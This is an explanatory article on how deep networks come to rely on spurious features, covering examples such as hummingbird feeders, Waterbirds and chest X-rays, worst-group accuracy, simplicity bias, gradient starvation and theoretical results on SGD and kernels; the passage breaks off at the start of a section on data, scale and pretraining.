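# Spurious features in deep networks: how they arise and whether feature-level analysis can flag them before deployment

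## What is a spurious feature, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that a neural network uses to choose a label, even though the property is not part of the concept the label stands for. A network that sorts photographs by animal may take a bird feeder as evidence of a hummingbird because many of its training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder. The bird's shape and plumage are core features because they are part of the concept "hummingbird", whereas the feeder only tends to be nearby. A decision rule based on the feeder is called a shortcut. It works while new photographs resemble the training photographs, but fails when a photograph shows a hummingbird without a feeder or a feeder without a hummingbird.

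Researchers study this failure under several headings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias, the Clever Hans effect and distributionally robust optimisation among them, and complain that each community mostly cites its own members. The standard examples come from images, where anyone can check whether a feeder is in the picture.

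### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. In a deep network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The last layer turns the activations into one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

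In many image networks that last step is a plain weighted sum. Write $\phi_j(x)$ for the $j$-th activation that image $x$ produces in the next-to-last layer, $w_{kj}$ for the weight that class $k$ gives to this activation, and $b_k$ for a constant. The logit of class $k$ is then

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k .$$

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) base their analysis in *Spurious Features Everywhere* on this sum because each term is the contribution of one activation to one class. The network they searched has 2,048 activations at this point. A single activation need not match a single thing a person could name, so researchers usually approximate a feature by a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many activations. Moving along the "feeder" direction would correspond to increasing or decreasing the amount of feeder in the image.

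The ordinary training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network's weights to make the average loss on the training examples as low as possible. The loss is a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions, and it doesn't measure whether the properties used to make them belong to the concept. If a feeder and a wing lower the loss equally, training therefore reinforces the use of both equally.

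### From a correlated feature to a harmful one

Neuhaus and colleagues concede that spurious features are hard to define properly, and instead describe how a harmless feature becomes dangerous. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some feature $s$. The feature is *correlated* with the class when some images contain both and some contain the feature without the class object. Taken literally, this condition is very weak, since almost any feature appears with a hummingbird in some image. Their explanation in words is stricter, requiring that the feature occur frequently with the class object but not imply that the object is there. Correlation in this sense depends only on the images, not on any network.

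A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when a classifier learns to treat it as a feature of the class. This isn't always a problem. People use context too, and a blur beside a feeder is more likely to be a hummingbird than the same blur beside a ski lift. The feature becomes *harmful* when it alone can make the classifier predict the class in an image that contains no object of that class.

A classifier can learn a spurious feature even when most training images for the class don't contain it. In ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, a feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. The classifier does learn the features of the bird, but it also learns to predict "hummingbird" from the feeder alone. When Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, four different ImageNet classifiers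 labelled them "hummingbird".

In their account, harmful features come in two forms. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts class $k$ on images that contain only the feature, such as an empty feeder. This may not lower test accuracy, because a test set may contain hardly any empty feeders. In a *spurious shared feature*, two classes both occur with the feature, but one of them has more such images in the training data. Water jets, for example, appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains. The classifier associates the jet with whichever class shows it more often and then mislabels images of the other class that contain one.

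Hummingbird feeders can do both. They have parts that mimic flowers, and flowers also appear in photographs of bees. The classifiers labelled pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, even though "bee" was an available class and the bee was clearly visible.

### Encoding and reliance

A network *encodes* a feature if someone can read the feature from its activations, and it *relies* on the feature if changing the feature changes the output. Encoding a feeder is not enough to make the feeder a spurious feature.

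Suppose a toy network sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and its last layer receives only two activations. Activation $a$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird; activation $b$ is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. A positive logit means "waterbird". If training produces the logit $2a + 0b$, the network ignores the background even though its last layer receives $b$. A duck in a meadow has $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, so its logit is 2 and the network correctly labels it a waterbird. If training instead produces $a + 3b$, the same duck's logit is $1 - 3 = -2$, and the network labels it a landbird.

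Researchers often test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a concept from the activations. A probe for the background would succeed perfectly with either set of weights, because the activations contain $b$ in both cases. Ablation, which means removing a component from the activations and observing the output, distinguishes the two cases. With $b$ set to zero, the duck's score under $2a + 0b$ stays at 2, while its score under $a + 3b$ rises from −2 to +1, which corrects the label. The network relies on the background only with the second set of weights, but an auditor who used only the probe would conclude that it does so with both.

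Attribution maps give more direct evidence than probes of what a network relies on. An attribution map scores each part of one input by how much it contributed to one output, and is usually drawn as a heatmap over the image. If the map for a "hummingbird" output is brightest on the feeder, that is reason to suspect the network relies on the feeder, but not proof. Neuhaus and colleagues describe earlier attempts to detect spurious features with attribution methods as a mixed success.

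### What a held-out test measures

Developers normally judge a classifier on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. This guards well against memorisation but offers little protection against shortcuts, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and carry the same correlations. Delzer and Bender make this point about both the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, and the final test set.

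The arithmetic is easy to follow on Waterbirds, a benchmark built for the purpose. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), it has 4,795 images, each combining a bird from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with a land or water background from Places, a collection of scenes. The label is "landbird" or "waterbird", so the images fall into four groups by label and background. The majority groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, where the background, which is the spurious feature, agrees with the label. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Because the images are composites, an experimenter can set the strength of the correlation. The code that accompanies *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) includes scripts for changing the backgrounds and the relative sizes of the groups.

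A set of 1,000 such images might include 950 with the usual background and 50 without it. We can compare a classifier that uses only the background with one that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background. The split within each group is invented for illustration.

| Group | Images | Background-only classifier | Bird-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 100% | 90% |
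| Waterbird on water | 250 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0% | 90% |
| **Average over all images** | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| **Worst group** | | 0% | 90% |

The background-only classifier is right on 950 images and wrong on 50, so its accuracy is 95% overall and 0% on the minority. A fresh set of 1,000 images from the same source will again have about 950 with the usual background, so the score will still be about 95%. Testing on a million images would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the failure. Average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies weighted by group size, so total failure on 5% of the data can lower the average by at most five points.

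A developer who compares the two classifiers by average accuracy will release the one that relies only on the background. Its accuracy in use will depend entirely on how often birds appear in their usual habitat. If half of them appear in the wrong one, its accuracy will fall from 95% to 50%.

The usual answer to this is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of class and spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, that means the lowest of four numbers. It would expose the background-only classifier. Real networks are rarely so extreme, but *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* found that ordinary ERM training reached only 60% on the minority in a task where random guessing gives 50%. The measure remains standard. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside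 average accuracy, and also uses worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose training settings and decide when to stop training.

It is of limited use before release because somebody must already have named the spurious attribute and recorded it for every test image. The makers of Waterbirds knew the background of each picture because they had pasted it in. Delzer and Bender point out that such group labels are rarely available in practice and that annotating by hand is often infeasible.

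The minority groups are also small, almost by definition. With ten waterbirds on land, each image changes the measured accuracy by ten percentage points. If the true accuracy in that group is 60%, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 10}$, or about 15 points. Delzer and Bender deliberately worked with scarce data and very strong correlations, conditions a hospital might face, and found that having too few minority examples in the validation set made choosing and tuning models unreliable.

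A good score on the worst group may not even carry over to other members of the same group. The 2025 paper changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority but kept the same four groups, and most of the existing methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The score is therefore evidence only about the groups someone thought to define, with roughly the makeup they had when tested.

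### A horse, a hospital and an alloy

The nickname "Clever Hans" comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof when its owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked it questions. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, concluded that no trickery was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps neared the right number. Pfungst's test exposed this because it separated the cue from the right answer, which more sums under von Osten's usual conditions would not have done.

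The best-known medical counterpart is a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. According to Delzer and Bender, the network judged an X-ray by marks that showed which hospital had taken it, rather than by the state of the lungs. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the marks helped to predict it on X-rays from those same hospitals. Neuhaus and colleagues cite the same case and attribute the detector's poor generalisation from one hospital to another to its use of these marks.

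The problem persists in newer work. In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and collaborators at Case Western Reserve University published a study in *Communications Materials* of two networks that use X-ray diffraction patterns to estimate how much of a titanium alloy is in each of two crystal phases. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, one network first trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, while the other also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned both on just 250 measured patterns. The two were similarly accurate in conventional tests, but robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network without the simulated patterns was using background texture and pixel noise, while the other was using the Bragg reflections, the part of the pattern that the crystal structure produces. These networks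 output proportions, not classes, so "harmful" in the strict sense of Neuhaus and colleagues does not quite apply, but here too the accuracy score did not reveal the spurious features.

### Spurious for which task?

Pixel noise is clearly a spurious feature when a model estimates crystal phases, because nobody wants the estimate to depend on it. Spurious features are harder to identify in cancer pathology, because the shortcut there can be real biology.

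Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, examined networks that infer molecular properties of a tumour from microscope images of its tissue. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from four major types of cancer, according to the University of Warwick's release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. One target was mutation of the gene BRAF. These mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which a tumour accumulates errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A network can therefore do well on BRAF by picking up the signs of MSI, which Branson compares to "predicting rain by looking at umbrellas". When the researchers tested within subgroups, for example only on MSI-positive tumours, accuracy fell substantially.

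Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. MSI is a real property of the tumour, and pathologists have their own reasons for wanting to know about it. In a network trained to detect MSI, the same activations, with the same weights, would be core features. Similarly, if we kept every Waterbirds image but changed the task from classifying the bird to classifying the background, the water would become the core feature and the duck the spurious one.

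Where the system will run also matters. If a hospital used the pneumonia network only to decide which of its own X-rays a doctor should read first, and its mix of patients never changed, the marker would be valid statistical evidence about how common the disease is. Relying on it becomes a fault if the buyer wanted the network to read the lungs, or if the network moves to another hospital.

Measurements on the network alone therefore cannot settle whether a feature is spurious. Ablation can show that an output depends on a direction, and a set of images can suggest what the direction represents, but someone still has to say what the label was supposed to mean. The definition of harm that Neuhaus and colleagues use leaves less to argue about, because one can show the classifier an empty feeder and see which label it gives, but people must first agree that the feeder is not part of the hummingbird.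 The definition also works better for visible objects than for a class such as a gene mutation, whose absence no one can see in a picture. Even with objects, people sometimes disagree. In the ImageNet search by Neuhaus and colleagues, one person marked 337 components of the network's activations as spurious, and 322 remained after a second person checked them and removed the disputed ones.

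## Why does training pick a spurious feature when a better one is available?

If the background and the bird predict the training labels equally well, a network that uses only the background reaches the same loss as one that uses only the bird or a mix of the two. Because the data and the loss don't determine which of these networks training returns, the result depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and how fast each weight grows. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out score.

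One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, not a neural network. Early infections in the model grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, the rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the first leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second to a peak of under 5%. In their simulation, predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure started.

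Training can also pick a spurious feature because using it gives a lower loss than the right feature alone can. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case a classifier needs the ink to reach the lowest possible loss. This differs from an underspecified problem, where a network that used the right feature would have scored just as well.

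Retraining helps tell these situations apart. If the loss favours the shortcut, every retrained copy should show the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a spread of only 0.11 points. Across vision, medical and language applications, they found that copies with nearly equal scores behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one behaviour.

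Linear models can vary in the same way. The group built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data that differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. The predictors all did about equally well on British test subjects, but their scores varied much more on "non-British" subjects. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

When a spurious feature and the core feature predict the labels equally well, training can end up with the spurious one. But the tie doesn't explain why this happens so often, or why it sometimes happens even when the spurious feature predicts the labels less well.

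### Simplicity bias

The earliest general answer is that ordinary training finds simple rules first and may never learn complicated ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. On a *linear* coordinate, negative examples lie below zero and positive ones above, so the boundary needs one piece. On a *5-slab* coordinate, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four.

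Shah and colleagues generated data with 50 coordinates, one linear and the rest 5-slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. The most robust classifier would use all of them, since an error in one coordinate would then matter little. To see which coordinates trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label but leaves its distribution unchanged. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slabs at once had no effect. The results were the same with 249 slabs. When the researchers deleted the linear coordinate and trained again, accuracy returned to 100%, so the networks were able to learn the slabs.

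The MNIST-CIFAR dataset places a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks trained on these images relied on the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues also tested a case where the complex feature was better than the simple one, which neither earlier experiment did. They added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while every slab (now with seven bands) still predicted 100%. After a search over training settings, six networks of different sizes scored between 94% and 95% on test data, and about 50% once the linear coordinate was shuffled. The networks relied on the simpler feature even though using a slab could have raised their test accuracy by about five points.

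Shah and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified dataset and a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent makes the weight on the linear coordinate roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the weight on the slab, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias for such networks and established it without relying on hand-designed features.

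The argument is weaker for feeders than for slabs, because Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are the simple ones. This seems reasonable for Waterbirds, since a patch of blue is strong evidence of water, whereas a duck's appearance changes with the direction it faces. It is much less obvious for the tumour networks that learned microsatellite instability instead of a BRAF mutation, because nobody has counted the pieces in the decision boundary for either feature.

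### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes an outcome. *Gradient starvation* is a mechanism that can produce it, and it follows from the shape of the usual loss function. Give each example a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and let $f(x)$ be the network's logit. The *margin* $m = y f(x)$ is positive if the prediction is right, and it grows with confidence. The loss on the example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the strength with which the example pushes on the weights is proportional to

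$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}} .$$

At the start of training, $m$ is near 0 and this factor is 0.5. If the network soon learns to use the water in the background and reaches a margin of 5 on a photograph of a duck, the factor falls to 0.0067. The photograph also shows a bill and webbed feet, but it now pushes the network towards using them only about one seventy-fifth as strongly as it did at the start.

The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to frequency: a feature that appears in most examples of a class slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned the idea into a general definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

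$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0 ,$$

so that strengthening one feature in the data weakens the response to the other. The paper contains a proof that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, roughly meaning that they occur in the same examples. The proof covers two classes, two features and a linearised network.

In a small demonstration in the same paper, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes of points in the plane. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, led the network to learn a straight boundary very close to points of both classes. It still did not learn a curved boundary with longer training, dropout, weight decay or a different optimiser.

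The fading does not affect the minority groups. If a network relies on the background, a photograph of a duck on land has a negative margin. At $m = -5$ the factor is 0.993, so the photograph influences training almost as much as any single example can, but there are few such photographs.

### The choice of optimiser matters

Shah and colleagues reported extreme simplicity bias with every optimiser they tried. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) qualifies this by comparing stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient on a small random batch of examples, so a weight with ten times the gradient of another moves ten times as far. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the two weights move at a similar pace and the weaker feature falls behind less.

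A two-layer network trained on three clusters of points with gradient descent provably ends with a straight boundary that uses one coordinate. With a simplified Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient, the network ends with a bent boundary that uses both coordinates. Experiments are consistent with these results.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, patch colour switched at test time | 66.6% | 86% |
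| Digit above vehicle, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit above vehicle, worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |

In their version of the digit-and-vehicle task, the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. The network trained with SGD got under 1% of its worst group right. Yet when Vasudeva and colleagues kept all its earlier layers and refitted only the last one on balanced data, that accuracy rose to 71%. The activations evidently encoded the vehicle well enough to use, while the original last layer relied on the digit. (Some of this information would probably pass through untrained layers too, so the 71% doesn't measure only what training added.)

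The bias therefore depends partly on the optimiser. Adam reduced it a good deal, but a worst-group accuracy of 14% is still far below chance.

### A shortcut competing with XOR

Most proofs about spurious features either linearise the network or train it one layer at a time. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse an ordinary two-layer network trained with SGD, from random initialisation to the end of training. Their task is small enough to work through by hand.

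Each input is a list of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits: $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they match, or $y = -x_1 x_2$. The third bit is the spurious feature. It agrees with the label with probability $1 - \lambda$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger correlation and a smaller minority group. All remaining bits are noise. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the inputs look like this:

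| First bit | Second bit | Label | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 in 90% of cases |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 in 90% of cases |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 in 90% of cases |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 in 90% of cases |

A rule that uses the first two bits together is always right, and a rule that uses the third is right 90% of the time. But the third bit has a correlation of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ with the label, while the first bit has a correlation of 0. Among the rows labelled $+1$, the first bit is $+1$ once and $-1$ once, and the same holds for the rows labelled $-1$. The second bit also has a correlation of 0, so neither half of the core feature predicts the label on its own.

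This fits a more general finding about the order of learning. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how networks develop during training, cites evidence that networks trained with SGD first learn differences between the classes' average inputs, then differences in how pairs of input variables vary together, and only later more complex differences. A network that follows this order would learn the third bit first because it changes the class average, while the XOR shows up only in the pairs.

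**The first push.** The network has $p$ hidden neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x) ,$$

where $w_j$ holds neuron $j$'s weights on the bits and $a_j$ is its weight in the output. A neuron is *on* for an input if $w_j \cdot x$ is positive. All weights start out random and very small, so every output is close to zero and every example pushes equally hard. For a single neuron, dropping the index $j$, the push on its weight for bit $i$ is then

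$$a \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\, y\, x_i \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{neuron is on}) \,\big] .$$

At the start of training, a neuron is active on about half of all inputs, almost independently of the label. The push on the third weight is therefore about $a \times 0.8 \times \tfrac12 = 0.4a$.

For the first weight, $y x_1$ simplifies to $-x_2$, so the push depends on how much the second bit affects whether the neuron is on. If it had no effect, the push would be exactly zero. The effect is slight because the second bit's weight, $w_2$, is only one of $d$ weights of similar size. The push is roughly $-0.4\,a\,w_2 / \lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's weight vector. Its size is typically about $0.04a$ with 100 bits and $0.004a$ with 10,000. The third bit therefore gets a push ten times as strong as the first bit's with 100 bits, and a hundred times as strong with 10,000.

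The weak push still helps, because in a neuron with positive $a$ it moves $w_1$ away from $w_2$, which gradually makes the neuron respond when the two bits differ. The network can learn the XOR this way, but it has to build on a tiny accidental asymmetry, whereas the third bit's direct correlation with the label is available from the first step.

**Sign alignment.** LaBonte and Muthukumar divide what follows into phases. The push on the third weight has the same sign as $a$, but in about half of the neurons that weight starts with the opposite sign. Those weights shrink, cross zero and then grow in the direction of $a$. With the settings of one of their simulations (100 bits, step size 0.05 and $\lambda = 0.1$), a typical starting weight is a tenth the size of $a$ and each step moves it by about a fiftieth of the size of $a$, so the crossing takes around five steps.

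**Exponential growth.** The third weight and $a$ now each grow in proportion to the other. Once they are similar in size, each step in this example multiplies both by about 1.02, so they double every 35 steps. The XOR weights are also growing exponentially, and nothing is slowing them yet, but they started so far behind that the sign of the output matches the third bit on nearly every input when this phase ends.

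**Suppression.** As the weights get larger, the examples stop pushing equally. Majority examples now have a margin of about $+\gamma$ and minority examples a margin of about $-\gamma$. Writing $\psi(\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$ and $\eta$ for the step size, the third weight $w_3$ changes at each step by roughly

$$\eta\, w_3 \big[ (1-\lambda)\,(1 - \psi(\gamma)) \;-\; \lambda\, \psi(\gamma) \big] .$$

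The first term comes from the majority and fades as $\gamma$ grows, as in gradient starvation. The second comes from the minority and pushes the other way. Growth slows, but if $\lambda$ is small enough, it continues for the rest of training.

The XOR weights grow much more slowly. Most examples now have a comfortable margin, so they contribute little to the gradient. Also, once the third bit determines whether a neuron is on, the first two bits almost never change that, and the small asymmetry that drove XOR learning disappears. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially small in the square of the spurious weight.

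**The theorem.** Their main result states that, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ and after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps (slightly fewer for larger starting weights),

$$\text{accuracy on the majority} \;\ge\; 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy on the minority} \;\le\; d^{-C},$$

for a large constant $C$. As the number of bits grows, the network becomes perfect on the majority and always wrong on the minority. The training length was not chosen to be unfairly short. Margalit Glasgow had proved in 2024 that a network of this type learns the XOR in about that many steps when the third bit is only noise. Adding the shortcut is enough to prevent it.

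The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority's share of the data must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. This is a more extreme correlation than in Waterbirds, where about 5% of images are in the minority. LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition on $\lambda$ only for the suppression phase, and their analysis of the early growth also holds for constant $\lambda$. The theorem also describes the network at one moment in training and does not cover what further training would do.

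### When the minority does not vanish

For a constant $\lambda$, the evidence is preliminary and comes from simulations and an idealised calculation. The formula for the third weight suggests a balance at $\gamma = \log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, about 2.2 for $\lambda = 0.1$, where its two terms cancel. At that point the large majority, which pushes weakly, offsets the small minority, which pushes hard. The two groups oppose each other only on the third bit, and both push in the same direction on the XOR.

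In the simulations with larger $\lambda$, the spurious weights first rose and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons began to pick up the XOR. The network eventually classified both groups correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculate when the XOR should overtake the shortcut in a single idealised neuron. Once the third weight has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

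$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} .$$

Taking a step size of 0.05 and an XOR weight that begins at 0.001, the formula gives these crossing times:

| $\lambda$ (minority share) | Steps until the XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 370 |
| 0.01 | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | about 11,400 |

The absolute numbers are not very reliable, because the calculation leaves out smaller terms and all interaction between neurons. In the simulation with $\lambda = 0.1$ and ten neurons, the XOR was still suppressed in the last phase. The trend is more informative. When the minority is rare, the network takes many times longer to learn the core feature, so a developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off could easily stop before the network learns it.

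A network can keep the spurious feature even after it learns the better one. In the simulations where the network learned the XOR, its neurons split into two separate sets, one carrying the XOR and the other the third bit, and the second set never disappeared. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this agrees with 2024 experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel, which also found that networks retain spurious features in separate subnetworks after learning the core feature. If this is common in larger networks, an auditor should expect to find spurious features encoded even in networks with good worst-group accuracy.

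### Two accounts from kernel theory

Two other papers from 2026 reach related conclusions by linearising the network. When a network is very wide, its weights barely move during training, and its output changes approximately linearly with them. A fixed function of pairs of inputs, the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), then measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another, and so governs the whole course of training.

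Such a kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs, each with an eigenvalue $\kappa_i$. With squared-error loss, the unlearned part of the labels along pattern $i$ shrinks over time as $e^{-\eta \kappa_i t}$, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derive the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) for a linear network trained on clustered data. They assume that most examples belong to clusters in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The eigenfunctions that line up with these large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut fastest.

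They also show that the imbalance outlasts training. If the centres of the clusters are perpendicular to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster with share $\pi$ of the data is

$$\frac{\pi}{V + \pi} ,$$

where $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%. If the clusters are tight, with $V = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, which is nearly even. If they are spread out, with $V = 0.5$, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, and the large cluster has five times the influence. Since this describes the best linear solution, longer training would not change it.

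Some researchers had attributed shortcuts to gradient descent's tendency to maximise margins. Lim and colleagues control the margins with a penalty on large logits, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, and show that the preference for shortcuts can remain. They conclude that margins are not the only major cause.

Every feature in a linear network is linear, so the shortcut in their result wins because it is more common, not because it is simpler. *Position* raises the possibility that the same is true of networks in general. What looks like simplicity bias may be a preference for patterns that occur disproportionately often, which nature or our methods of collecting data may happen to make simple. The noisy-coordinate experiment by Shah and colleagues is evidence that frequency is not the full explanation, because the complex features there were present in every example and predicted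 the label better. Simplicity and frequency probably both matter, but they are hard to vary separately in photographs.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, put both into one condition. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the data, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and the core feature. They prove that the network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

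$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c .$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, which was 0.8 in the XOR example. With a 95% majority it is 0.9, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to meet the condition. With a 60% majority, the spurious feature would have to be five times as strong as the core feature. When the condition holds, training starts with a period in which the network's expected loss on every minority example is higher than if it output zero, and its expected loss on every majority example is lower.

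Fazla and Hashemi compared this prediction with the training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. They cut the training images of landbirds on land into bird and background and recorded the logits for each part during training. The logits for the background levelled off much sooner than those for the bird. This supports the predicted order but does not test the inequality, because the paper deliberately leaves "strength" undefined and there is no way to calculate $\beta^s$ for a real image feature such as a lake.

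The kernel accounts and the XOR theorem each cover something the other leaves out. Lim and colleagues can describe what remains after training, and they also took measurements on real photographs. On Waterbirds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues in a small convolutional network concentrated on the background. But the kernel accounts assume that the weights hardly move. Such a network cannot build new features, and building one is the hard part of learning XOR. Fazla and Hashemi analyse the core and spurious features as if separate subnetworks carried them. In the XOR network, both features start out in the same neurons, and interference between them does the damage. Separate subnetworks appeared only in the simulations with larger $\lambda$.

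### What remains unproved for large networks

LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge that their setting is far from practice. Their proof covers a two-layer network with binary inputs, one core feature, one spurious feature, and fresh examples in every batch. An image classifier has dozens of layers, trains on the same photographs many times, and has many candidate features. The theorems can't be used to calculate how much simpler or more frequent a feature must be for a large network to rely on it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the amount of training data can also affect which features a network relies on.

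Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that in image, speech and language networks, training concentrates each weight matrix on progressively fewer directions. Removing the weaker half of the directions left performance close to that of the full network. Yunis proposes defining simplicity bias as this concentration, so that no one has to name the features. To test the definition on the digit-and-vehicle images, Yunis trained a four-layer network, identified the three leading directions of each weight matrix, reset the weights and trained again with those directions blocked, then repeated the process.

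Over successive rounds, the networks began to use the vehicle, which is the core feature. Training error stayed near zero in every round, which confirms that solutions based on the vehicle had been available from the start without raising training loss. Validation error rose, however, because vehicles are harder to classify than digits. A developer who picked the round with the best validation score would therefore have chosen a network that relied on the digit.

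The same procedure failed on larger image classifiers, and Yunis knows of no general solution to simplicity bias. It is unclear whether the leading directions of a large network correspond to its simplest features.

The theorems also seem to conflict with the retraining experiments. In the XOR model, almost every random start leads to the same shortcut, but D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs that differ only in their seed can produce networks with different shortcuts. Both findings can hold if real data contain several spurious features of similar strength, so that small differences in the starting weights determine which one a network learns. In that case, an auditor who has searched one trained network would have to search again after it is retrained on the same data.

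## Do more data, larger models or pretraining remove spurious features?

A developer who suspects that a network relies on spurious features can collect more data, train a larger network, or start from one pretrained on a broad collection of images or text. Each option tends to raise average accuracy, but none reliably removes spurious features, and each can introduce new ones.

### When more data pays for a better rule

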